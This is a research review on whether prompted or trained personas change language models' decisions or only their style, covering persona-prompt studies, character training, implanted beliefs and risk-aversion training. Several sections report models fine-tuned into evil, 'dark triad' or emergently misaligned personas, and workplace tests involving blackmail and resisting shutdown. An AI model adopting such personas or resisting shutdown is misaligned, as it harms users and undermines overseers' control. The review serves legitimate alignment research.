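In people, too, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions and attitudes predicted behaviour about as well as intentions do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. On the same tasks, the best correlations for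 broad traits were about 0.07.

Much of this agreement seems to come from the model reading its own earlier answers. When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, the link between them disappeared for sycophancy. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't make behaviour match them. If researchers ask a model prompted as a communist about private property and then have it divide a budget in the same conversation, its answer may influence the division. They should therefore measure stated preferences and decisions in separate conversations.

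### One decision problem in three stories

A persona that changes decisions in one task may not have the same effect in another. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *The Story Shapes the Agent* with three text games that share one decision structure. The model plays a student investigating a disease outbreak, an engineer tracing a computer fault, or a detective solving a diamond theft. Each game has four stages, six locations and seven versions of the case. At each turn the model reads a document, talks to a character, runs a test or moves to another location. It can use each source of information only once per stage.

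The researchers wrote ten personas based on learning styles, such as a methodical reader, a sociable learner and someone who trusts first impressions. Each description was about 80 words long and identical in all three games. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played every version of the games with every persona three times, totaling 1,890 sessions.

The story had a much larger effect than the persona. The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, averaged over the personas. The remaining actions were moves.

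| Action | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking to characters | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Running tests | 6% | 7% | 19% |

For these three kinds of action, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. For the fourth, moving between locations, the persona mattered slightly more than the story, but only in Llama. Wang and colleagues think the models learned from their training text that doctors talk to people and engineers read manuals. Reading more was associated with success in the computer game, but GPT-4o did worse in the disease game when it talked more.

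The computer game has five characters to talk to and the other two games have seven, but this difference is too small to explain why talking fell from 29% to 6%. The ratio of 5 to 31 also depends on which personas and stories the researchers chose. The ten learning styles they used as personas are fairly similar to one another, and more distinct personas, such as a pirate or a tyrant, might have accounted for a larger share of the variation.

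Within a single story, the personas had large effects. In the disease game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% with one persona to 100% with another, so the prompts changed more than the models' style. But a persona's effect in one game poorly predicted its effect in another.

The researchers trained a classifier to identify the persona from a record of the model's behaviour in one game, then tested it on another. It was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten personas. This result probably exaggerates how much the personas changed between games, because the classifier could have missed differences between personas that were still present. After training on the computer game, where talking is rare, it labelled 96.7% of sessions in the disease game as the sociable persona, presumably because every persona talks more there.

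### The consistency index and its shuffled baseline

Wang and colleagues also used a measure that removes the story's overall effect. They describe each persona's behaviour in a game with 16 numbers, such as the share of actions spent reading and the number of places visited. For each number, they subtract the average over all ten personas in that game and divide by the standard deviation. The resulting profile shows how a persona differs from the others in the same story. The consistency index is the average correlation between a persona's profiles in the three pairs of games:

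index = [r(disease, computer) + r(disease, theft) + r(computer, theft)] / 3

An index of 1 means the persona stands out in the same way in every story, and an index near 0 means it stands out differently in each. For the sociable persona in GPT-4o, the three correlations were −0.23, 0.13 and 0.76, which average 0.22.

The researchers shuffled the persona labels 1,000 times and recalculated the index each time to see how large it could get by chance. Of the shuffled values, 95% fell below 0.33. A shuffled label resembles an arbitrary identity in that it has no systematic connection with the behaviour attached to it. At least five of the ten personas exceeded 0.33 in Llama, where the sociable persona reached 0.80, compared with one in GPT-OSS-120B and none in GPT-4o. Whether a prompted persona carries over to a new task therefore depends heavily on the model.

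### Taking out the action words

The sociable persona had the highest average index across the three models. Its description includes the words "conversation" and "discussion", which correspond directly to one of the four actions on the menu. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why the persona carried over, so they replaced "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" with "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". In GPT-4o, the index fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

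This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. The original 0.22 was already below the shuffled baseline of 0.33, so there was little reliable consistency to lose. Nearly all of the fall came from one pair of games, the computer fault and the diamond theft, where the correlation dropped from 0.76 to 0.22. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the new wording is much harder to understand, which could have weakened the persona by itself.

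A second rewrite, which removed the action words from a persona that wants to examine every source once, changed the index more, from 0.86 to 0.37. But the same paper reports an index of about 0 for this persona in GPT-4o, so it is unclear what the 0.86 represents.

Word counts give the explanation less support. The persona that trusts first impressions has no action words in its description, yet it ranked second on the index. The persona that examines every source has four action words but ranked ninth, perhaps because those words apply equally to every action. Across the ten personas, the number of action words did not significantly predict how well the classifier recognised a persona in a new story, although ten personas are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

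Wang and colleagues report a stronger result for the number of what they call behavioural anchors, which explained 65% of the variation in the index. But they define an anchor as a behaviour in which a persona differs from the average in the same direction in all three games. A persona with many anchors will have a high index almost by definition, so this figure can't show that wording is the cause.

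Direct orders worked better than descriptions, but the story still had an influence. When the researchers told GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on one activity, that activity became more common in eight of nine combinations of order and game. Its share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. An order to run more tests had no effect in the diamond theft.

### A surgical chair described by rules or by traits

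Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) provide a better test of the action-word explanation in *Consistent but Biased*. They simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discuss a patient and one, the chair, makes the decision. The 20 patients came from published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which worn vertebrae and discs press on the spinal cord in the neck. Every run of a case replayed the same reports and risk assessments, and only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed.

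Without a persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%. A consultative chair, who asks colleagues for their opinions, did so in 52%, so having a persona did not by itself change the decision much. The personas mainly affected timing. The avoidant chair usually ordered more tests first, and surgery remained the plan in at least 88% of runs with every persona.

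These personas contained rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly and rejecting objections, so the results could partly reflect obedience to instructions. The researchers therefore wrote second versions that describe only personality. For instance, the autocratic chair's self-esteem depends on being right, and the avoidant chair is anxious and worries about blame. The researchers banned words such as "operate", "surgery", "test", "delay", "wait" and "family" from these descriptions.

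| Chair and behaviour | No persona | Persona written as rules | Persona written as traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: operates immediately | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant: operates immediately | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Autocratic: warning signs left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic: plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: brings the family into the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

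The trait descriptions preserved 57% of the autocratic effect on the decision to operate immediately and 76% of the avoidant effect. A prompt therefore doesn't have to name an action to change the decision. A model can apparently infer that an anxious surgeon would wait, even when the prompt never mentions surgery or waiting.

In the last three rows, traits alone had little or no effect. Ignoring warning signs, leaving out a fallback plan and passing a hard decision to the family would all break norms of good medical practice. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may suppress such behaviour unless a prompt explicitly asks for it. They didn't test this, but it would explain why the chair became hasty without becoming careless. The autocratic chair still dealt with as many warning signs as before, even though its description included an inclination "to stop weighing further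 evidence".

Rules that named an action did not always produce that action either. The avoidant chair was told to prefer the non-operative option, conservative care, but chose it in only 3% of runs.

The effects on timing also appeared when the researchers reworded the rules or ran the chair and deputy on a different model, though they tried each change on only ten cases. Since the deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, some of the effect may have come from the deputy raising fewer objections.

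Professional roles seem to influence decisions less than temperaments do. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 to act as various specialists on 100 cases of gastrointestinal cancer. The roles changed its language but not the structure of its decisions. One possible reason is that "anxious" and "autocratic" describe ways of deciding, while specialists on a cancer team are supposed to follow the same guidelines, so the name of a specialty does little to suggest a different treatment.

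### From a personality to a move in a war game

Most personas don't include a way of making decisions. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, used 50 short persona descriptions, including a retired intelligence officer, a genealogist and a child laughing at a street performer. Their game, PERIL, is similar to the board game Risk. Before playing, the model sets priorities for possible moves, such as attacking the player with the most territory, and a program then chooses moves according to those priorities.

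When the researchers asked for the priorities directly, the personas had little recognisable influence. The researchers had another model rate how strategic each character seemed. For GPT-4, these ratings barely correlated with the characters' skill in two tournaments (0.08 and 0.05).

They then had GPT-4 answer a personality questionnaire in character. One item was "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions". A fixed key, which the model didn't see, converted the answers into priorities. The correlations rose to 0.49 and 0.40. The geopolitical strategist finished first in one tournament and the laughing child last, although a person afraid of throwing things away came fifth. Results for the other models were more mixed. For Llama 4, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.57 with the questionnaire and from 0.09 to 0.35 without it.

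GPT-4 could evidently infer something about how a strategist would play, but did so only when the researchers broke the problem into statements about preferences. Their key then connected those preferences to moves. The result fits a broad version of the action-word explanation, in which a persona influences decisions once its own wording or a questionnaire links it to the available moves. It is weaker evidence that the persona would affect decisions by itself, since the model contributed only self-reports.

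### Personas that real users write

The prompts in these experiments came from researchers or from collections of invented characters. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used requests from logs of real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role. Eight models answered each request with and without the role. Both versions included the same added requirements, such as using exactly eight sentences or no commas.

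In every model, the role reduced the share of answers that met all the requirements, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the requirements, so this result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of quality. Answers with a role scored higher for expert depth and for completing the requested procedure in seven of the eight models, but slightly lower on both in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the words "as a data scientist" were added to a request about detecting sepsis, one model gave specific methods and warnings about patients with brain injuries instead of a generic outline.

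The effect goes beyond style because it concerns whether the model follows the user's requirements. It is also hard to explain with action words, since being a cardiologist doesn't imply a preference for using commas. The model may have given more weight to sounding like an expert and less to the requirements, or any extra sentence about who it is might have distracted it. Ji and colleagues can't separate these possibilities because they compared each role only with no role. A third version assigning an irrelevant identity would have helped.

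### Names and favourite colours

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested personal details that should not affect how well a model answers questions. These details are the nearest thing in this literature to an arbitrary identity. They gave nine models 27 sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some prompts assigned the model one of twelve names, such as "Your name is Gustavo", and others assigned one of six favourite colours.

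The names and colours significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of the question sets, depending on the model and the kind of detail. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. Telling models that irrelevant details shouldn't affect their answers helped only the largest ones.

These figures overstate the typical effect, because for each question set the researchers compared the worst-performing name or colour with no persona. If no name or colour had any real effect, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of producing a significant drop by luck, 14% of question sets would still show a drop for at least one of six colours (1 − 0.975⁶), and 26% for at least one of twelve names. The lowest figure, 14% for colours in Qwen2.5-3B, could therefore be due to luck alone, but the 59% for colours in Llama 3.1 70B is far higher than luck would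 produce. In a regression across all models and tasks, names and colours also lowered accuracy.

Sometimes the irrelevant details helped. On 3% to 14% of the question sets, depending on the model, even the worst name or colour gave better results than no persona. Since every name helped in these cases, the improvement can't be due to what any one name means. It probably comes from having a line about the model's identity in the prompt. This is the mildest form of the "any new self-description" explanation.

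A model with no assigned identity is thus a poor baseline for a model given one in a prompt, even when that identity is only a name. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured accuracy rather than values, and nobody has yet reported how much assigning a model a favourite colour changes its attitude to shutdown.

### When a prompted identity reaches decisions

The action-word explanation, that a prompted identity changes decisions when its wording names an available action, is partly right. Direct orders usually made the named action more common, and the autocratic chair dropped its fallback plans only when rules required a short plan. But the trait-only chairs changed their decisions even with the relevant words banned. In the investment experiment described earlier, models put more money into risky assets when they acted for a man, though "man" doesn't name an action. And "agreeable"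 nearly names the act of agreeing, yet it hardly affected how often models gave in to a user.

A broader explanation fits these results better. A prompted identity seems to change a decision when the model can infer which option the character would choose and nothing stronger settles the choice. An action word makes the character's choice easy to infer. A temperament can be enough if the decision is about speed or caution. In the surgical cases, the evidence often allowed either an immediate operation or more tests, so temperament could affect the choice. Medical norms more strongly discouraged ignoring warning signs. The story can also outweigh the identity, as it did in the three games.

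The effects of names and colours are better understood as a disturbance that almost any change to the prompt can cause. Neither explanation fits them, since no one could infer the correct answer to an algebra problem from a love of green.

The two explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could distinguish them. Researchers could first ask a model with no assigned identity which option each character would choose and how confident it is. They would then write two equally readable versions of every identity, one with action words and one without. If the action-word explanation is right, decisions should shift only when the prompt contains action words. If the inference explanation is right, decisions should shift in both versions wherever the model was confident about the character's choice.

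### What this implies for "you are a communist"

The prompt "You are a communist" doesn't name any action, but it would almost certainly change a model's vocabulary and its stated opinions about property. Its effect on decisions should depend on the task. If the model has to divide a bonus among five employees, a communist's choice is fairly easy to guess, and the model may well give more to those who need more. Communism offers little guidance if the model has to choose between a steady fund and a riskier one, or decide whether to add a privacy clause to a monitoring proposal.

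Finding no change in responses to the monitoring proposal would therefore be weak evidence that the communist identity is superficial. The model might have fully adopted an identity that has no clear implications for the proposal. The prompt telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious has fairly obvious implications for shutdown and privacy, so comparing the two identities on those outcomes would partly measure how much guidance each prompt provides.

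The wording of the prompt also determines what a positive result would mean. Here are four ways to assign the identity for the bonus task:

| Kind of wording | Example | What a change in the division would show |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "You are a communist." | The model inferred the choice from the identity |
| Attitude | "You believe that need matters more than merit." | The model applied a stated value to a new case |
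| Attitude and general intention | "You believe this, and intend to act on it whenever you share things out." | The model carried out a general intention in a task the prompt didn't mention |
| Rule | "Divide bonuses according to need." | The model followed an instruction |

The third kind resembles the personas in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of risky choices by pairs of AI agents. Each persona combines an attitude towards risk with an intention about how to act on risky choices, with no mention of the study's foraging task. This makes the persona more likely to affect decisions without giving the model the answer. The fourth kind provides almost no evidence about identity, because a model with no politics would follow the same instruction.

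The comparison identities need to imply a view on the task as clearly as the tested identity does. A toaster identity implies no view on bonuses, so a difference between the communist and the toaster could come from having any view at all rather than from communist views in particular. A capitalist who rewards output and a traditionalist who rewards seniority would be better comparisons for this task. Researchers could also assign a few names and favourite colours to measure how much adding any personal detail to the prompt changes the decisions.

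They should also pose the same division problem in several stories, such as sharing out a bonus at a firm, rations on a ship and computing time among a group of AI systems. The consistency index, checked against shuffled labels, would show whether the communist persona differs from the others in the same way in every story. If the persona favours need at the firm but seniority on the ship, the prompt has changed some decisions without giving the model a general preference for sharing by need.

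## Identities given by training: changes in style and changes in decisions

Trained identities are harder to dislodge than prompted ones, but the evidence so far does not show that they affect a model's decisions more. A prompt with the same content often changes a model's answers as much as training does, or more. Training changed decisions most clearly when the training data showed the model making such decisions.

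### Trained characters under pressure

Maiya and colleagues gave their eleven characters to three small models by prompting, steering and training. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and had a classifier guess the character from each reply. Prompted models often answered as an ordinary helpful assistant instead. Steering preserved the characters well in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. On average, the classifier recognised the trained characters most reliably.

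In the first stage of training, each model learned to imitate a larger model playing the character. In the second, it trained on its own in-character writing about itself and conversations with itself. To test the second stage, the researchers had the original model answer a question and then asked the trained one to say more, which makes it more likely to continue in the original model's tone. On a scale where 1 means perfect recognition, Llama scored 0.79 after the first stage and 0.95 after both, and Qwen went from 0.66 to 0.86.

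Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the models prefer to express. A prompt offered two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. A judge then inferred the choice from the reply. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three had learned a loving character, the average was 0.87. The models acted on these preferences instead of just reporting them, but the choices concerned only manner, and the test didn't include tasks such as spending money or editing a document.

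Some of the eleven characters, such as the poetic and mathematical ones, have little to do with most values. All the trained models are public, so a researcher could give each one the choice between the steady fund and the riskier fund, and use these characters as comparisons for the loving or the malevolent one without training any new models.

### Measuring how deeply a model believes something

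An identity is partly a belief about oneself, so tests of belief are useful here. The most thorough tests are in *Believe It or Not*, which taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B and looked for three signs of deep belief.

- Generality means that the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
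- Robustness means that the belief survives scrutiny, such as the four-turn debate described earlier.
- Internal representation means that the model's activations for the false statement resemble those for true ones. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations.

Prompts did about as well as training documents on generality, and with both methods an ordinary probe classified most of the false facts as true. The clear advantage of training was robustness. A stricter probe, trained on implanted facts about other subjects, could still identify most implanted falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that this needn't mean the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have detected quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their many expressions of surprise.

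The behavioural tests produce a score called the implanted belief rate:

rate = answers that fit the new fact / (answers that fit the new fact + answers that fit the old one)

The judge discards ambiguous answers, which can make the reported rate misleading. In an invented example, one copy gives 12 answers that fit the new fact, 3 that fit the old one and 85 that are ambiguous, so its rate is 80%. Another copy gives 60 answers that fit the new fact and 40 that fit the old one, so its rate is 60%, although it used the new fact five times as often. A toaster copy that avoids most questions about its hardware could therefore seem to believe the new fact firmly, so researchers should also report how many answers the judge discarded.

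These tests covered isolated facts, not beliefs about what is right or wrong. Claims such as "AI systems deserve moral consideration" are at least partly moral beliefs.

### A belief that needed a reminder

The experiment with the fictional research consortium used several of these measures. It trained Qwen3-32B on the equivalent of about 23 million tokens (short pieces of text) of material announcing a finding that certain AI systems are moral persons. The trained model scored high on belief depth, and so did the original model when its prompt included a summary of the finding.

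The belief rarely came up unless something reminded the model of it. When a user planned to delete an annoying language model, the trained model did not object. When the user added that the language model was a "long-horizon agent", a term from the training documents, the trained model reasoned that deleting it might be comparable to ending a person's life. The trained model's answers changed most in the interview about AI welfare, which dealt with the subject directly. Even in that interview, it rejected disabling a shutdown, and some of the change in its scores came from the judge marking it down for inventing the consortium.

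The five workplace scenarios were less direct. Besides the deletion task, they included a shutdown of the model itself, a chance to blackmail an executive, an unpaid AI that wanted compensation, and a scarce resource that could go to either a human or an AI. The trained model behaved normally in these scenarios, but this is weak evidence. It went through each one only five times, and the original model often completed only four runs, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

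The model may have failed to recall the finding, or it may have held the belief without applying it to the job. One could test this by rewriting the deletion request to say that the year is 2027 and the service is a long-horizon agent. If the model then objected, the problem was recall, but if it still deleted the service without comment, the belief did not affect its decision.

Only the original model served as a comparison in these scenarios. The author also wrote a version in which the consortium reaches the opposite conclusion, but used it only to construct test questions. Training a copy of the model on that version would show whether the conclusion mattered, or whether thousands of documents about AI personhood make a model argue about the subject regardless of their conclusion. Another copy could be trained on documents in which the consortium settles an unrelated question, such as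 how to classify clouds.

### Identities that the data only implies

Training can also assign an identity without stating it, as when a model trained on archaic bird names then answered like someone from the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes answering as such a person among its target behaviours. It forbids seven terms in the training data, including "Victorian" and "industrial revolution", presumably so that the data doesn't reveal the identity. Most of the 81 test questions concern the date or the model itself, but some, such as where to go when seriously ill, could show whether the model's advice changes.

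This method would make a useful comparison for the model that says it is conscious. A model that learns an identity from bird names gets no practice in describing itself, so such practice couldn't explain any change in its values. But a nineteenth-century person would be a poor arbitrary identity for many moral questions, because people of that period had well-known opinions on them.

### Maria and the park ranger

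Another experimenter rewarded Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for not calling themselves AI and left them to find a replacement identity. The training used about 200 questions about identity. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on each of three criteria: avoiding any mention of being an AI (60% of the reward), giving an engaging answer (20%), and having a coherent identity (20%).

Mistral's persona was Maria, a Catholic who was usually an American immigrant or the child of immigrants. At higher temperatures, the name sometimes changed to Jennifer or Roxana, but most of the background stayed the same. Llama's persona was different each time and was always an American with an outdoor, working-class life. But when the question was about an ordinary day, it was consistently a park ranger called Emily. When a question ruled out being human, Mistral's persona was a house cat.

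The experimenter then asked both models 40 questions, 35 of them on divisive subjects such as immigration, guns and religion. Compared with the untouched models, both gave more direct answers in every category and more progressive ones on most topics. These are changes in style and stated opinions, and the experiment did not ask the models to make any decisions.

Each model had only one training run. Maria appears in conversation after conversation, which shows that this copy of Mistral is consistent, but a second run might have produced a different character. The judge may also have shaped the characters. Before the experimenter added the reward for engagement, the models settled on flat denials and evasions. Afterwards they produced life stories, and Mistral included its own in most answers to opinion questions. One commenter suggested grading answers only as pass or fail, with a pass for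 a coherent answer that doesn't claim to come from an AI, which would reduce the influence of the judge's taste.

The experiment compared the trained models only with the untouched ones, so it can't separate Maria's politics from the effects of the reward. But the two trained models ended up with rather different characters and still moved in the same political direction. If the opinions had come from the characters, a rural outdoor worker might well have become more conservative on guns. The shared direction suggests a common cause, such as the loss of the Assistant's usual reserve.

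### When directness looks like a change of values

Chat models often decline to take sides on politics. The judge in this experiment rated positions from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive), and a carefully neutral answer presumably lands near 3. Suppose that a model takes a side on a share c of the questions, and that those answers have an average position L. Its overall score is then

score = 3 + c · (L − 3)

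Suppose a hypothetical model's answers average 4.5 whenever it takes a side. If it takes a side on 20% of questions before training and 80% afterwards, its score rises from 3.3 to 4.2. L hasn't changed, even though the higher score looks like a clear move to the left. A commenter on the experiment gave much the same explanation, suggesting that dropping the Assistant persona made the models more confident and so exposed a leaning that earlier training had already given them.

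Users would still notice that the answers were more progressive, but it would be wrong to attribute those opinions to Maria or to say that the training had created them. To measure L, researchers can make both versions choose between fixed options, so that c is 1 for each. They can also train a copy that answers bluntly but still calls itself an AI. If that copy is equally progressive, losing the AI identity had little to do with the shift.

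The same problem arises outside politics. An Assistant asked about shutdown will often say it has no preferences, so any training that removes such disclaimers could produce more objections to shutdown. Decision tasks are less vulnerable because a model can't stay neutral about how to divide a budget if it divides one, though it can refuse the task.

### Harmful characters and what they say about themselves

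Most studies of trained characters concern bad ones. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance from an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, and trained comparison copies on incorrect advice with no particular character. The evil copies gave far more malicious answers, even on subjects they weren't trained on, while the copies trained on incorrect advice scored near zero.

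Some of this gap comes from the scoring. The judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts, so answers that were merely wrong didn't count. A copy that calmly recommends a bad repair could score as less misaligned than one that gloats about it, even if its advice is just as dangerous. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap is due to style.

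The evil copies kept their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general damage is an unlikely cause. By contrast, training the malevolent character from Maiya and colleagues lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same test from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because the character's description called for subtly misleading answers. Two "evil" characters can therefore affect the same model differently. Su and colleagues had no harmless character for comparison, such as a pirate who gives sound advice.

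*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) also compares its fine-tuned models only with unmodified ones. The fine-tuning targeted antisocial personality traits such as narcissism and psychopathy and changed the models' answers to moral dilemmas as well as to questionnaires. Differences between the models accounted for 49% of the variation in total dilemma scores. Answers to dilemmas are still stated preferences, since they have no consequences.

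A model's description of itself can also differ from its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They asked each copy 350 questions and had it choose whether a description of a safe AI or one of a harmful AI fit it better.

| Training data | Chose the harmful description | Gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts |
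|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last column counts the worst of ten answers to each question, which makes the models look worse than they would in a single conversation. A model with an independent 10% chance of giving a harmful answer each time would score 65% in that column. But all the copies answered each question ten times, so this can't explain why some described themselves as harmful and others as safe.

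The copies also had to recognise their own answers. The one trained on risky financial advice recognised 99% of its very harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code recognised only 14% of its very harmful answers, but 97% of its harmless ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference between training subjects, though it was smaller. A questionnaire about a trained identity can therefore give the wrong impression of what the model does.

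Weckauff and colleagues then combined three of the harmful datasets with the 600 answers that claim consciousness. When the claims came first, the models later rated themselves as more misaligned, but the share of harmful answers hardly changed. When the claims came last, both measures fell. Training on denials of consciousness reduced harmful answers about as much, so the reduction doesn't seem specific to claiming consciousness. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because data about self-awareness did not have the same effect. The researchers suggest that both the claims and the denials present the model as an AI reflecting on its nature, which may restore some of the ordinary Assistant.

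The order of training matters in other settings too. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), changing a model's default persona first can make the effects of later fine-tuning spread more widely to conversations with other system prompts. Copies in a comparison therefore need the same training history as well as similar final datasets.

The line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted between behaviour on trained and untrained subjects differed between personas. Flattery spread to new subjects at almost the rate at which the model learned it, whichever layers the researchers trained. Unsafe advice spread less readily. From medical questions to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The line also predicted flattery better in models left out of the fit, explaining a median of 94% of the variation, compared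 with 67% for unsafe advice.

The same method could show whether an identity affects decisions. Researchers would train many copies of a model to different strengths and plot how often each states its identity against how often it makes the choice they are studying. If copies that state the identity more often also use more of its vocabulary but don't change how they spend money, that would mean the identity mostly affects how the model talks.

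### The risk-averse agent and the mineral hall

One study of decisions did train an arbitrary identity. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted AI agents that prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on something much larger, because people could then strike deals with such agents even if their goals were bad. The target character values a gain of x dollars as

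u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

This curve flattens quickly. For a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is (0.368 + 1)/2 = 0.684, so the character values the toss at −100 · ln 0.684 ≈ $38, although it pays $50 on average. The character still takes good bets, for example choosing a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

The researchers trained four models on 960 open questions about uncertain choices, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. A second copy of each model, prompted with the character's description, scored the trained copy's answers word by word, and the trained copy learned to write more like the prompted one. The risk-averse character had twelve versions. The comparison characters were a risk-neutral one, a risk-seeking one, and the keeper of a mineral hall in a small town called Larkmoor. The keeper's ten traits concern honest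 labels, visitors and fluorite, and don't mention risk or money.

In the main test, the models were given an imaginary bank account and chose between gambles with stated probabilities, a format that did not appear in their training. The table shows how often they picked the risk-averse character's best option, averaged over three levels of stakes.

| Model | Untouched | Mineral hall | Risk-averse, average of twelve | Risk-seeking | Specific shift of the risk-averse character |
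|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 44.5% | 48.7% | 28.7% | 4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 22.2% | 77.2% | 3.7% | 55 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 21.6% | 32.2% | 17.2% | 11 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 19.3% | 68.6% | 3.0% | 49 points |

In the two Gemma models, the risk-averse character changed the choices far more than the mineral hall did, so neither retraining nor a new self-description can explain most of the effect. The mineral hall still more than doubled the rate in Gemma-4-12B, perhaps because a meticulous curator sounds cautious.

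The arbitrary identity is even more informative about side effects. Dhoot and colleagues report that risk-averse training made all four models score higher on a questionnaire about preferring near-term rewards. The next table compares the changes, in percentage points, on that questionnaire and on one about seeking wealth.

| Change from the untouched model | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
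|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term reward, risk-averse average | +13 | +19 | +39 | +18 |
| Near-term reward, mineral hall | +7 | +4 | +20 | −1 |
| Wealth, risk-averse average | −2 | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Wealth, mineral hall | +21 | +23 | +14 | +12 |

About half of the near-term-reward effect in the Qwen models also appears in the mineral-hall copies, so that half isn't specific to risk aversion. In the Gemma models, most or all of the effect is specific to risk aversion. The mineral-hall identity changed the wealth score more in every model than any of the twelve risk-averse versions did. It is unclear what a higher score means, because the risk-seeking character, for whom there is "no such thing as enough", scored much lower than the original models. A higher score may indicate less interest in wealth, which would fit the mineral-hall character's devotion to a small-town museum.

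The mineral hall is a reasonable arbitrary identity for the gambles but a poor one for questions about wealth. With it as the comparison, the risk-averse character's specific shift on wealth in Gemma-4-12B would be about −20 points, nearly all of it due to the mineral hall. Testing several unrelated identities would have made this obvious.

At the end of training, the mineral-hall copies were still about two to three and a half times as far from their prompted teachers in KL divergence as the risk-averse copies were from theirs. The mineral-hall copies may have learned their identity less completely, in which case the table understates the effect of that identity. Each copy also came from a single training run.

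Dhoot and colleagues compared the best risk-averse version of each model with its own prompt. The prompt alone produced the target choice in 85–88% of gambles in all four models. Training matched this in the Gemma models, with 86% and 91%, but reached only 54% and 39% in the Qwen models. The trained Qwen models did better on other kinds of decision, such as committing to an option through a tool call or dividing a budget, where they averaged 90% and 95%, slightly above their prompted teachers. Those tests left out the mineral hall character, so nobody knows how much an unrelated character would have changed the same decisions.

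Gemma-4-31B, the largest model, also learned a cruder trait than the one in its description, which specified "risk-averse, not timid". It put nothing into any gamble in the budget task, and it turned down all 64 offers in a test where accepting was the right choice.

Descriptions worded as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". In Gemma-4-31B, identity statements averaged 80% and procedures 57%. With the prompted surgical chairs, by contrast, rules had changed decisions more than traits did. Traits may work better in training because a model can apply them to situations that no rule covers, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to draw a firm conclusion.

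### Where decisions moved

The studies of trained identities reached different levels of outcome, and most of them lack the same kind of comparison.

| Identity and training data | What changed | Main comparison | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven characters; answers and writing about themselves | Style and choice of manner | The same characters by prompt or steering | The harmless characters, tested on decisions |
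| A moral person; documents about a fictional finding | Stated preferences, but few decisions | Untouched model | Documents with an opposite or irrelevant finding |
| Anyone but an AI; rewarded replies | Style and stated opinions | Untouched model | An equally blunt AI |
| Evil, sycophantic or hallucinating; answers in character | Style and advice | Copies trained on incorrect advice | A harmless odd character |
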